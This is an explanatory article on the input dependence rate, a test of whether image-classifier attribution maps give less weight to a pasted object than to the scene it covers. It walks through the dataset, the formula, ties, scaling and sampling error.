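# Input dependence rate: testing whether attribution maps respond when an object is added to an image

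## Attribution maps and the problem of checking them

The input dependence rate (IDR) is a test for attribution maps, which are heatmaps meant to show which parts of an image mattered to an image classifier. Yang and Kim (2019), then at Google Brain, proposed it in *BIM*. Researchers add an object that does not help the classifier with its task to an image, then count how often the map scores that part of the image lower than before. The test is indirect because of how attribution maps are produced and how little there is to check them against.

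### What the maps measure

To a computer, an image is an array of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. An image classifier takes that array and returns a number for each class, called the class score or logit. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Here $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ on image $x$. Most classifiers also use a function called softmax to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one, $P_c = e^{S_c}/\sum_j e^{S_j}$. Attribution methods usually work on the scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, when they searched for the image that best represents a class. The probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score of "cat" fell.

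An attribution map is an array that gives each pixel a score for how much it mattered to the classifier's output, usually the score for a single class. Many authors call it a saliency map. An attribution method is a procedure for producing these maps, and different methods use quite different definitions of "mattered".

The simplest is the plain gradient:

$$M_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

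A gradient map measures how much the class score would change in response to a very small change in each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues motivated it with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$, in which the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the gradient gives the weights of that function. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses.

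The gradient has a well-known flaw called saturation. These networks contain many rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero, so their output is flat over some ranges of input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, and the input gets no credit for this increase.

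Gradient times input multiplies the two arrays pixel by pixel:

$$M(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. This product doesn't solve saturation, because it is still zero wherever the gradient is zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, also point out that if black is encoded as zero, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, however heavily the classifier relied on it.

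Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, does deal with saturation. It starts from a baseline image $x'$, typically all black, fades gradually from there to the real image, and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$M_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the input's attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the attributions sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Computing them takes between 20 and 300 runs through the network instead of one.

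Gradient maps also look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivatives fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise $z_i$:

$$M_{\text{SG}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_{\text{grad}}(x + z_i), \qquad z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

They recommended noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by looking at the pictures.

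*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation passes the signal back through a ReLU only if that unit was active. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever it is negative, so only paths that raise the class score remain. The maps are crisp, but Springenberg and colleagues noted that the result is no longer a true gradient.

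Grad-CAM works much further up the network. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids $A^m$, called feature maps, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average gradient of the class score over its $Z$ cells, add the weighted grids together and discard negative values:

$$\alpha_m = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^m_{ij}}, \qquad M_{\text{GC}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m \alpha_m A^m\Big)$$

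The Grad-CAM map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells in the networks used, and is enlarged to the size of the image. But it depends strongly on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map for either animal, whereas Grad-CAM highlighted only the cat for "cat" and only the dog for "dog". Multiplying the two maps gives Guided Grad-CAM, which is meant to be both sharp and class-specific.

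*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced contrastive excitation backpropagation. Plain excitation backpropagation starts with a probability of one on the output unit for a class and passes it down layer by layer. Each unit $i$ divides its share among the units $j$ that feed it, in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight, $a_j w_{ji}$, and connections with negative weights get nothing. The contrastive version repeats this for an imaginary unit with the sign of every weight flipped ("not an elephant"), subtracts the second map from the first and keeps the positive values. In a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the plain map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra, and the subtraction removed most of that highlighting.

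### Why a sensible-looking map may be wrong

Attribution methods routinely disagree about the same image and the same network, and there is no ground truth to check them against. Datasets often record where an object is, but not which pixels a network used. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026), in discussing how to score such maps, notes that the evidence is internal to the model and need not coincide with the annotated region. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A map that highlights the water is faithful, meaning it reflects what the classifier relied on, but it looks like a mistake and scores poorly when compared with the outline of the boat. A map that highlights the boat looks correct and scores well, even though it misrepresents what the classifier used.

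Sundararajan and colleagues faced this problem with a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, where integrated gradients highlighted pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. The network may have learned to associate leaves with cabbage butterflies, or the method may have been wrong. One possible test is to alter the highest-scoring pixels and see whether the class score falls, but it may fall only because the altered image is unlike the training data. They reported that no empirical test they could think of distinguished faults in the method from faults in the network or artefacts of altering the image, so they argued from axioms instead.

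The remaining option is to judge maps by eye, which people do badly. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map explains what a network has learned, then destroying what the network has learned should change the map. They took Inception v3, a standard classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting next to the output and working down to the first layer. At each stage they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals.

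The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely changed, even after all the network's learned weights had been randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's outline was still visible after several stages of randomisation, and similarity measures that ignore the sign of the scores stayed high. When the signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost as soon as the randomisation began, a change that someone looking at the heatmaps would have missed.

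A second experiment shuffled the training labels instead of altering the weights. The networks memorised the random labels, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on their training images but doing no better than guessing on new ones. For one such network, guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of a handwritten zero.

Adebayo and colleagues traced much of this to the image itself. Multiplying the gradient by the input makes the image visible in the map, whatever the gradient is. Even a single convolutional layer with random weights produces gradients that stand out along edges. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps. A viewer who expects an explanation of the label "bird" can therefore mistake an outline of the bird for one.

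Researchers disagree about how much a failure on the randomisation test proves. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, and cites earlier findings that the same method does well or badly depending on the network and the task. It also objects to comparisons that drop the signs, a serious concern for integrated gradients given the split above. Passing does not prove much either. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the test as a necessary condition that even naive methods should meet, and observes that SmoothGrad, which passes, decays into something like a noisy edge detector rather than plain noise. I would use the test only to expose maps that have little to do with the network, since it cannot find the errors in a map of a network that works.

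### Arranging for one thing to matter less

An attribution map can give high attribution to a part of an image that matters little to the classifier (a false positive) or low attribution to a part that matters a lot (a false negative). A faithful map would do neither. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, similarly defines a faithful explanation as one that picks out every region that substantially influences the output and no others. Yang and Kim concentrated on false positives, especially those that cover a recognisable object such as a dog, because people are more likely to believe them.

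Counting false positives in an attribution map requires knowing that some part of the image is unimportant to the classifier. A classifier can be trained so that dogs are useless to it, but Yang and Kim saw two problems with simply requiring low scores on dogs. A worthless method that assigns zero to every pixel would get full marks. Different methods also use different scales, so a score of 0.3 might indicate an important region in one map and an unimportant one in another.

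The input dependence rate (IDR) tests an attribution method by comparing its maps for two versions of the same image. Nobody can say how important a region is in absolute terms, but an experimenter who controls the training images can make one feature matter less than another and check whether the maps reflect the difference. If dogs appear equally often in every kind of scene, a dog doesn't help a classifier identify the scene, but the bamboo behind it does. The test pastes a dog into a photograph of a bamboo forest, runs a scene classifier on the image with and without the dog, and checks whether the map scores the patch lower when the dog covers it. The IDR is the share of such image pairs in which it does.

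This partly answers the concern raised by Sundararajan and colleagues, which was about networks whose behaviour is unknown. Here the experimenter has deliberately trained the network to behave in a certain way, and can measure whether the training worked before looking at any map. Yang and Kim also considered this a harder test than randomisation, because the network stays intact and accurate, and the map has to reflect a difference between two parts of an image rather than just change when the weights are randomised.

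Yang and Kim posted the preprint in July 2019 as BIM (Benchmark Interpretability Methods), with a title that described evaluation "with Ground Truth". They revised it later that year and renamed it BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods). The revised text refers to relative feature importance, a more modest and more accurate claim. Both versions include the IDR as one of three measures, and later authors cite the work under either name.

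## The image pairs and the scene classifier

The IDR counts a map as wrong when the map scores a pasted dog higher than the patch of scene the dog covers. This is fair only if the dog matters less to the classifier than the patch does. Yang and Kim tried to guarantee this through their choice of training images, then checked the trained network in several ways. The choice of images provides most of the support for this assumption. Some of the checks are weaker evidence than they seem, and the two versions of the paper give different values for one of the numbers.

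### Building the images

The objects come from MSCOCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday photographs in which annotators traced the outline of each object, so a program can cut out a dog without its surroundings. The scenes come from MiniPlaces, a dataset for a computer vision course. According to MIT's *MiniPlaces Challenge*, it covers 100 kinds of scene, with 1,000 training and 100 validation photographs of each, all shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels.

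Yang and Kim took ten object classes, including backpack, bird and dog, and ten scene classes, including bamboo forest, bedroom and corn field. For each image, they rescaled an object to between a third and half the size of the scene and pasted it at a random position. If those fractions refer to length, the object fits in a box 43 to 64 pixels across, covering between a ninth and a quarter of the image. They made 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations of object and scene, or 100,000 in total. Every image has both an object label and a scene label, so the same images can train an object classifier or a scene classifier.

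Each composite and the same photograph without the pasted object form an image pair. PyPI's *BAM*, the download page for the data and code, lists 90,000 training and 10,000 validation images of each kind. The download also includes a mask for each validation composite, marking the pixels the object hides. These pixels are the covered region, and the same mask locates them in the image without the object.

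Yang and Kim left out scene photographs that already contained any of the ten kinds of object. Real dogs appear in bedrooms more often than in bamboo forests, so a classifier trained on photographs of them could learn to use dogs as a clue to the scene. The labels supplied with MiniPlaces can't have been enough for this filtering, because they list the objects in only 3,502 of the 100,000 training photographs.

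The cut-outs have problems too. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, starting from all 80 MSCOCO object classes and all 100 scenes. They found that a huge number of the cut-outs were tiny, unrecognisable fragments, so they placed each one on a black background, ran an object detector on it, and kept it only if the detector classified it correctly with more than 50 per cent confidence. They then dropped the classes with fewer than 500 remaining cut-outs, which left 53 classes. They also ran the detector on the scenes and discarded any photograph in which it detected an object with high confidence.

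Object fragments barely weaken the logic of the original dataset, since part of a dog reveals no more about the scene than a whole dog. Yang and Kim point out that a plain grey square pasted on every image would serve the same purpose. However, a highlighted fragment is less likely to mislead people than a highlighted whole object, and the dataset used recognisable objects because highlighting them could mislead people.

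All of Yang and Kim's classifiers use ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network design. Yang and Kim started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned every layer on a random 90 per cent of the images and kept the other 10 per cent for testing.

Each scene class needs 10,000 composites, but MiniPlaces has at most 1,100 labelled photographs per class, so the average photograph must appear at least nine times with different objects on it. If Yang and Kim split the finished composites at random, nearly every test background also appears in the training set, and the accuracies below overstate how well the scene classifier would do on new photographs. I don't think this overlap is a serious fault, because the IDR doesn't need a classifier that generalises well, but it affects the error calculations.

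### Why the object gives nothing away

Each object appears in exactly 1,000 images of every scene class. Someone who knows only that an image contains a dog therefore knows nothing about its scene:

$$P(\text{bamboo forest} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000} = \frac{1}{10} = P(\text{bamboo forest})$$

The same is true of every other combination, so the object and the scene label are statistically independent. In general, this independence isn't quite enough, because two clues can be uninformative separately but informative together. But as long as the pasting ignores what is in the photograph, the object is unrelated to both the label and the rest of the picture, so it can't help identify the scene even in combination with the bamboo. The object only hides part of the scene, so training on scene labels doesn't reward the network for using it.

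Yang and Kim call the share of scene classes whose training images contain the added object its commonality, $k$. In the main dataset, $k = 1$. For comparison, they built ten smaller sets of 10,000 images each, with dogs as the only added object and $k$ ranging from 0.1 to 1.0. At $k = 0.1$, only the bamboo forest images contain dogs, so a dog is enough to identify the class. The other nine classes in that set have no pasted objects, according to PyPI, so the network could identify bamboo forests by detecting any pasted outline, without recognising the dog.

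Bamboo forest has the dog in all ten sets, so the chance that a training image with a dog shows a bamboo forest is

$$P(\text{bamboo forest} \mid \text{dog}) = \frac{1}{10k}$$

This falls from 1 at $k = 0.1$ to 1/5 at $k = 0.5$ and 1/10 at $k = 1$. When $k$ is below 1, a missing dog is also a clue, because every bamboo forest in the training set has a dog and its absence rules the class out. Both clues disappear only at $k = 1$.

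To test whether the networks had learned any of this, Yang and Kim removed the dog from the bamboo forest test images. Accuracy on those images dropped from 97 to 78 per cent at $k = 0.1$, and from 95 to 93 per cent at $k = 1.0$. Each set has only about 100 bamboo forest test images, so the second drop amounts to two images and could easily be chance. The first is more than four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), though it is smaller than one might expect given that a perfect clue was available. The network could still identify most bamboo forests from the bamboo.

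The drop doesn't shrink smoothly between these two values. It was slightly larger at $k = 0.2$, from 98 to 77 per cent, and further along, accuracy without the dog rose from 81 to 93 per cent between one value of $k$ and the next. The clue from the missing dog may explain why the drop stays large for so long, though not why it nearly vanishes before $k$ reaches 1. Commonality gives the experimenter rough, uncalibrated control over how much the dog matters.

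### Checking that the classifier disregards the object

The IDR itself uses the scene classifier from the main dataset. Yang and Kim tested it, along with the object classifier, on images with one ingredient missing. To remove an object they restored the original photograph, and to remove a scene they filled the background with grey. The first version of the paper gives these accuracies:

| Test images | Scene classifier | Object classifier |
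|---|---|---|
| Scene with object | 94.0% | 91.1% |
| Scene alone | 93.6% | 9.7% |
| Object alone, on grey | 9.8% | 93.1% |

The scene classifier scores 9.8 per cent on objects alone, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten classes. This confirms that the dataset is balanced, but it is almost no evidence of whether the network disregards objects. The object and the scene label are independent, so no classifier could do better than chance on these images. A network that answered "bedroom" whenever it saw a backpack would also score about 10 per cent.

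Comparing the same scene with and without its object is more informative. When Yang and Kim removed the object, 98.3 per cent of the scene classifier's correct predictions stayed correct. They also measured how far its output moved, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If $P$ and $Q$ are the class probabilities for the two images in a pair, it is

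$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P_c \ln \frac{P_c}{Q_c}$$

which is zero when they are identical and grows as they diverge. The median was $7.7 \times 10^{-8}$ for pairs with the same prediction and 1.0 for pairs with different ones. To give a sense of scale, a classifier with two classes that moved from 50 per cent confidence to 50.02 per cent would produce a divergence of about $8 \times 10^{-8}$. For a typical image, then, the object made practically no difference to the output. A median can hide a minority of images where it made more, and the tiny figure covers only pairs whose predictions already agreed.

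*Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) examined the networks' activations instead. Kim is a co-author, so this isn't a fully independent check, but the team trained new classifiers on the dataset, reaching 91 per cent accuracy on scenes and 80 per cent on objects. They then fitted linear classifiers to the activations at six layers to see whether they could detect three of the objects and three of the scenes. The linear classifiers detected the objects well in the deep layers of the object classifier, but not at any layer of the scene classifier.

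That is good evidence that the scene classifier discards most of the information about which object is present. However, a linear classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and a network could in principle react to a pasted shape without encoding what it is.

Detecting something in a network would have been much weaker evidence that the network uses it. Schrouff and colleagues could easily detect scenes in the deep layers of the object classifier, which doesn't need them for its task. In a separate experiment with pictures of red and green bars, they could detect colour perfectly in a network trained to recognise the bars' orientation, although changing the colour barely altered the network's output.

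### From "unimportant" to "less important"

The first version of the paper calls an object with $k = 1$ "unimportant", meaning that removing it doesn't significantly change the predictions. The second version, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019), drops this claim and says only that the object matters less than the scene pixels it covers.

The IDR depends on the new claim that the object hides pixels useful to the classifier. If the object and the blank wall behind it were equally unimportant, there would be no reason to expect attribution to fall. The new claim also requires different evidence, because uncovering useful pixels should improve the classifier's accuracy. When the object was removed, accuracy fell slightly in the first version, from 94.0 to 93.6 per cent, but rose in the second, from 94.0 to 95.5 per cent.

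Are these gaps larger than chance would produce? An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent images has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 94 per cent measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.24 percentage points, and the difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of a little over 0.3 points. The first version's fall of 0.4 points is 1.2 standard errors, which is unremarkable, while the second version's rise of 1.5 points is nearly five.

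This calculation treats the two sets of images as separate samples. Because they contain the same scenes, comparing them pair by pair is more precise. In the first version, the classifier's answer changed from right to wrong on about 160 images when the object was removed, and from wrong to right on about 120. The net loss of 40 has a standard error of $\sqrt{160 + 120} \approx 17$, which puts it 2.4 standard errors from zero, so it may not be due to chance alone. If the fall in accuracy is real, one possible reason is that every training image contained an object, which makes a scene without one slightly unfamiliar to the network.

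The repeated photographs, by contrast, increase the standard errors, because composites that share a background will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, with ten copies of each background that all behave alike, the standard errors would be about three times as large. The first version's fall would then be well within what chance could produce, and the second version's rise would be only about 1.5 times the enlarged unpaired standard error. The actual increase is probably much smaller. I think the rise is probably real and the fall is doubtful.

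Sampling error can't explain why the versions disagree. In both versions, the scene classifier scores 94.0 per cent on images with objects and 9.8 per cent on objects alone, which suggests that it is the same network. The same network would get the same score on the same scene-only images, but that score rose from 93.6 to 95.5 per cent. Either the images or the calculation must have changed, or the network did and the matching figures are a coincidence. The release notes that Yang and Kim published under the old name list the same sets of images, in the same sizes, as the later notes, so they don't show which explanation is right.

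Accuracy changes only when a prediction flips, so the second version also reports how often the scene classifier became more confident once the object was gone. According to the text, this happened for 86.7 per cent of correctly classified images, and confidence stayed roughly the same in the rest. But the accompanying table appears to give 79.5 per cent for the scene classifier and 86.7 per cent for the object classifier. Yang and Kim probably copied the number from the wrong column.

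Both figures are large majorities, so the general claim still holds. But under the IDR, a fall is the correct result for every image pair. With the lower figure, about one pair in five lacks this evidence that the object mattered less than what it covered, compared with one in seven or eight with the higher figure. The count also includes rises of any size, and if the first version's KL divergences are a guide, most of them were tiny.

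## How the rate is calculated

Each image pair gets a yes or no based on its two attribution maps, and the IDR is the share of pairs that get a yes. Yang and Kim give a short formula, but the result also depends on how they processed the maps beforehand, which they describe less precisely.

### From two maps to one number

The formula uses the raw output of an attribution method. Elsewhere in the paper, Yang and Kim say that they used only positive attributions when computing their measures, and an appendix describes how they capped and rescaled some of the maps for display. On the most natural reading, they computed the IDR from maps prepared in the same way, which gives this procedure:

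1. Run the scene classifier on the image pairs and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. Compute an attribution map for each of the two images, using the same method, and average over the colour channels so that each pixel has one score.
3. Set negative scores to zero.
4. Find the map's 99th percentile, the value that 99 per cent of its pixels do not exceed, and lower any higher score to that value.
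5. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1. The lowest score is normally zero by now, so this amounts to dividing by the cap from step 4.
6. Average the scores over the covered region, using the same mask for both maps.
7. Count the pair if the average is lower with the object than without it.
8. Divide the count by the number of pairs.

Yang and Kim drop misclassified images so that the classifier's mistakes don't count against the attribution method. They don't specify whether the classifier must be right about both images in a pair or only one. The choice makes little difference, because nearly all of the classifier's correct predictions stayed correct without the object. Requiring both is still safer, because if each map is computed for the predicted class, a changed prediction would mean comparing maps for two different classes.

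The average in step 6 is the region score, $g$. If $M_p(x)$ is the processed score of pixel $p$ in image $x$, and the mask $B_p$ is 1 inside the covered region and 0 elsewhere, then

$$g(x) = \frac{\sum_p B_p\, M_p(x)}{\sum_p B_p}$$

Suppose the covered region has only four pixels. With the dog present, they score 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0, so $g = 0.6/4 = 0.15$. Without the dog, the same four positions show bamboo and score 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, so $g = 1.4/4 = 0.35$. Adding the dog lowered the region's score, so the pair counts toward the rate.

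For $N$ image pairs, with $x_i^{+}$ the image that has the object and $x_i^{-}$ the one that doesn't, the rate is

$$\text{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,g(x_i^{+}) < g(x_i^{-})\,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Here is an example with five pairs, starting with the one above:

| Pair | $g$ with object | $g$ without object | Lower with object? |
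|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.22 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.10 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.60 | Yes |

Three of the five pairs count, so the IDR is 60 per cent.

Dividing by the size of the region does not change any of these results, because both images in a pair use the same mask. Yang and Kim need the division for another BAM measure, which averages region scores over many images with objects of different sizes.

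### Ties and the reversed definition

Yang and Kim describe 1 − IDR as the false positive rate, which would be 40 per cent in the example. But the object gets more attribution than the scene behind it only in the third pair. In the fourth pair, the region gets no attribution in either image, so the maps would not mislead anyone about the dog. That pair counts as a failure because the formula requires the attribution to strictly fall.

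Li and colleagues use the same name for a rate that runs the other way. Theirs counts the pairs in which the region score rises:

$$\text{IDR}_{\text{reversed}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\,g(x_i^{+}) > g(x_i^{-})\,\big]$$

A lower rate is therefore better. They also describe it as a rate over the entire dataset, whereas Yang and Kim specify correctly classified images. In the example, the original rate is 60 per cent and the reversed rate is 20 per cent. The tied pair, which counts under neither definition, makes up the other 20 per cent. The two rates and the share of ties add up to 100 per cent, so converting one rate into the other requires knowing the share of ties.

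The choice of definition matters most for a worthless method that gives every pixel the same score. Its region scores are identical with and without the object, so every pair is a tie. The original IDR and the reversed rate are then both 0, which is the worst possible result under the original definition but the best under the reversed one. Reversing the definition without changing how ties are treated therefore lets such a method get the best score, which Yang and Kim had prevented.

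Exact ties are very unlikely for a gradient map, in which the covered region contains hundreds or thousands of pixels with noisy scores. They can easily happen with Grad-CAM, because its maps are coarse and its final ReLU turns negative values into zero. Li and colleagues' maps for ResNet50 have 7 by 7 cells, so an object a third to half as wide as the image spans only about two to four cells in each direction. If those cells and their immediate neighbours are all negative before the ReLU, the region score is exactly zero. (The neighbours matter because enlarging the map to the size of the image usually blends adjacent cells.)

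A tie can also hide a real fall in attribution. Suppose the value in each of these cells is −0.1 without the object and −0.8 with it. The ReLU turns both into 0, and the pair counts as a failure. No method can pass on a pair whose region score is already zero without the object, because the score cannot go below zero. The IDR therefore counts a failure even when the object lands on a part of the scene where zero attribution was correct.

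The IDR is close to the sign test, a standard statistical procedure that also uses only the direction of change in paired measurements. Ties are usually discarded in the sign test, which would give the example a score of 3 out of 4, or 75 per cent. Giving each tie half a point would produce 70 per cent. The simplest remedy is to report falls, rises and ties separately.

### How scaling can reverse a verdict

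Each map in a pair has its own cap, so step 5 can divide the two maps by different numbers. Suppose that the average raw attribution in the covered region falls from 2 to 1.5 when the object is added, while the largest value in the map (after capping) falls from 10 to 5. Then

$$g(x^{-}) = \frac{2}{10} = 0.2, \qquad g(x^{+}) = \frac{1.5}{5} = 0.3$$

The region's average raw attribution fell by 25 per cent, but the map's cap fell by 50 per cent, so the region's scaled score rose and the pair counts as a failure. The scaled score falls only if the ratio of the region's average to the cap falls.

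The opposite error is also possible and may be worse. A method might draw a bright outline around the dog and give little attribution to its interior. The region's raw average might then rise from 2 to 3 while the cap rises from 10 to 20, so that $g$ falls from 0.20 to 0.15. The pair would count as a success even though the dog now has the image's brightest pixels. Capping at the 99th percentile doesn't rule this out. One per cent of a 128 by 128 map is 164 pixels, and an outline around a box the size of these objects contains roughly 170 to 250, so the outline alone could set the cap.

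The cap does help with isolated extreme values. If one pixel scores 1,000 and no other pixel scores above 10, dividing by the maximum would reduce the rest of the map to 0.01 or less. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* explains that the maximum of a random sample from a normal distribution keeps growing as the sample gets larger, whereas a percentile approaches a fixed value. The same paper points out that preparing a map for people to look at is a different goal from preparing it for numerical comparison. Yang and Kim's capping and rescaling come from preparing maps for people to look at.

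*Visual-TCAV* (2024) provides direct evidence that scaling each map separately distorts comparisons between images. The paper presents a method for mapping where a chosen concept, such as stripes, appears in an image. In an experiment with artificial tags, the activation on images without the tag was 0.0001 for one tag and 0.0003 for another when the upper bound was the maximum over a set of example images. When each map was scaled by its own minimum and maximum, these figures rose to 0.44 and 0.27. Stretching every map to fill the range from 0 to 1 makes something look important in every image, even where nothing is.

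The IDR does not need scaling, because it compares each method only with itself, and multiplying both maps by the same positive number never changes which region score is lower. Scaling also does not make the scores of different methods fully comparable. On Li and colleagues' ResNet50 scene classifier, the average region score for the object after normalisation was 0.261 with Grad-CAM and between 0.019 and 0.029 with the other four methods.

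Raw scores also have a weakness. If adding the object halves every gradient in the image, the covered region's raw score falls even though the region matters as much as before relative to the rest of the image. Scaled scores, which measure attribution relative to the strongest attribution in the image, would be equal, and the pair would be a tie. Computing the IDR both ways would show how many verdicts depend on whether the scores are scaled.

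### Positive scores only

Yang and Kim keep only positive attributions because they are looking for false positives. This choice can change the verdict. For example, a covered region might have two pixels that score 2 and 2 without the object, and 1 and −5 with it. If negative values are set to zero, the average falls from 2 to 0.5. If absolute values are used instead, it rises from 2 to 3.

There is a good case for using absolute values with the plain gradient. A negative gradient means that brightening the pixel would lower the class score, so the classifier is just as sensitive to that pixel as to one with an equally large positive gradient. Keeping only positive scores makes more sense for a method whose negative scores mean evidence against the class, if the goal is to find what supported the prediction.

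Recent evaluations often use absolute values. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) takes them because its reference masks show where the relevant signal is but not whether it raises or lowers the output. It then scales each map to its 99th percentile. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on several network designs, also takes absolute values and rescales each map to between 0 and 1. Rescaling each map separately can change the IDR, because the IDR compares sizes across two maps. It doesn't affect tests that only rank the pixels within one map, because it preserves their order.

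*Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) lists such processing choices and the choice of model output to explain among the factors that make evaluations of attribution methods unreliable.

### The baseline and sampling error

An IDR of 60 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what a method would score by chance. Yang and Kim measured a baseline of 50 per cent by using random masks instead of the object's own mask. A randomly chosen region has no connection to the object, so its average attribution should rise about as often as it falls. Li and colleagues describe the same 50 per cent as the performance of randomly attributed maps. If both maps are random noise, each is equally likely to have the higher average.

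Both arguments assume that ties are rare. If a fifth of the pairs are ties and the rest are equally likely to go either way, the expected score is 40 per cent under either definition, which looks worse than chance in the original version and better than chance in the reversed one. Scaling can also shift the random-mask baseline. If a bright outline around the dog raises the cap, the rest of the image becomes dimmer, and the attribution in a random region elsewhere will tend to fall. Computing a random-mask baseline for each method would be safer than assuming 50 per cent for all.

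The first version of the paper reports IDRs from 100 images. For 100 independent pairs, the standard error, calculated as for the accuracies above, is 5 percentage points at an IDR of 50 per cent, 4 points at 80 per cent and 3 points at 90 per cent. A method that performs at chance will score between about 40 and 60 per cent in 95 runs out of 100. The second version gives standard deviations over ten trials of 100 pairs. If the true rate is 80 per cent, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of about 4 points between single trials, but the average of ten independent trials has a standard error of 1.3 points.

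Comparing two methods on the same pairs is more precise than these figures suggest, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference. Suppose one method scores 80 per cent and another 74 per cent on the same 100 pairs. If the first alone succeeds on 10 pairs and the second alone on 4, the difference is 6 points with a standard error of about $\sqrt{10 + 4} \approx 3.7$, which is at best weak evidence that the first method is better. Ranking several similar methods takes many more pairs.

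Li and colleagues used 378,830 evaluation images. At a rate of 20 per cent, the standard error would be below 0.1 percentage points if the images were independent. Many of them must share a background, so the true error is larger, but it is probably still small. This error does not include variation between networks. Training the same classifier again could change its maps, and we could not measure that change by adding more images.

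### What counting directions leaves out

In the five-pair example, the second pair's fall from 0.22 to 0.20 counts as much as the fifth pair's fall from 0.60 to 0.05. A method could score an IDR of 100 per cent, meaning no false positives, by lowering every region score from 0.70 to 0.69, even though the dog would stay brightly highlighted in every image.

The IDR also doesn't reflect the size of failures. In the third pair, the region score rose by 0.30, more than it fell in the first two pairs combined. Across all five pairs, the average region score fell from 0.254 to 0.160, but the median fall was just 0.02. Neither the change in the average nor the median fall can be calculated from the IDR.

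Counting only the direction of each change prevents a few very large changes from dominating the result, as they can in an average. It also avoids relying on the size of changes, which depends on each method's scale, the problem the IDR was meant to avoid. A compromise is to require a minimum proportional fall. Yang and Kim use a threshold of 10 per cent in another BAM measure because they judged by eye that people could usually see larger changes. With that threshold, the second pair in the example, whose score fell by 9 per cent, would then fail, and the IDR would drop from 60 to 40 per cent. Reporting the distribution of changes alongside the rate would remove the need to choose a threshold.

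### The released software

According to PyPI, the script `bam/metrics.py` in Yang and Kim's released code computes all three BAM measures. The option `--metrics=IDR` selects the input dependence rate, and `--num_imgs` sets how many randomly selected images to use. The example command uses 10 images, which is enough to check that the program runs but gives a standard error of about 16 percentage points at an IDR of 50 per cent.

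The instructions define the IDR as the percentage of inputs for which adding an object makes the region "attributed as less important". This matches the direction of the original formula, but the instructions don't mention ties or scaling. The prebuilt BAM package is for Python 2, which has been unsupported since 2020, so anyone repeating the test today may well have to rewrite parts of the package.

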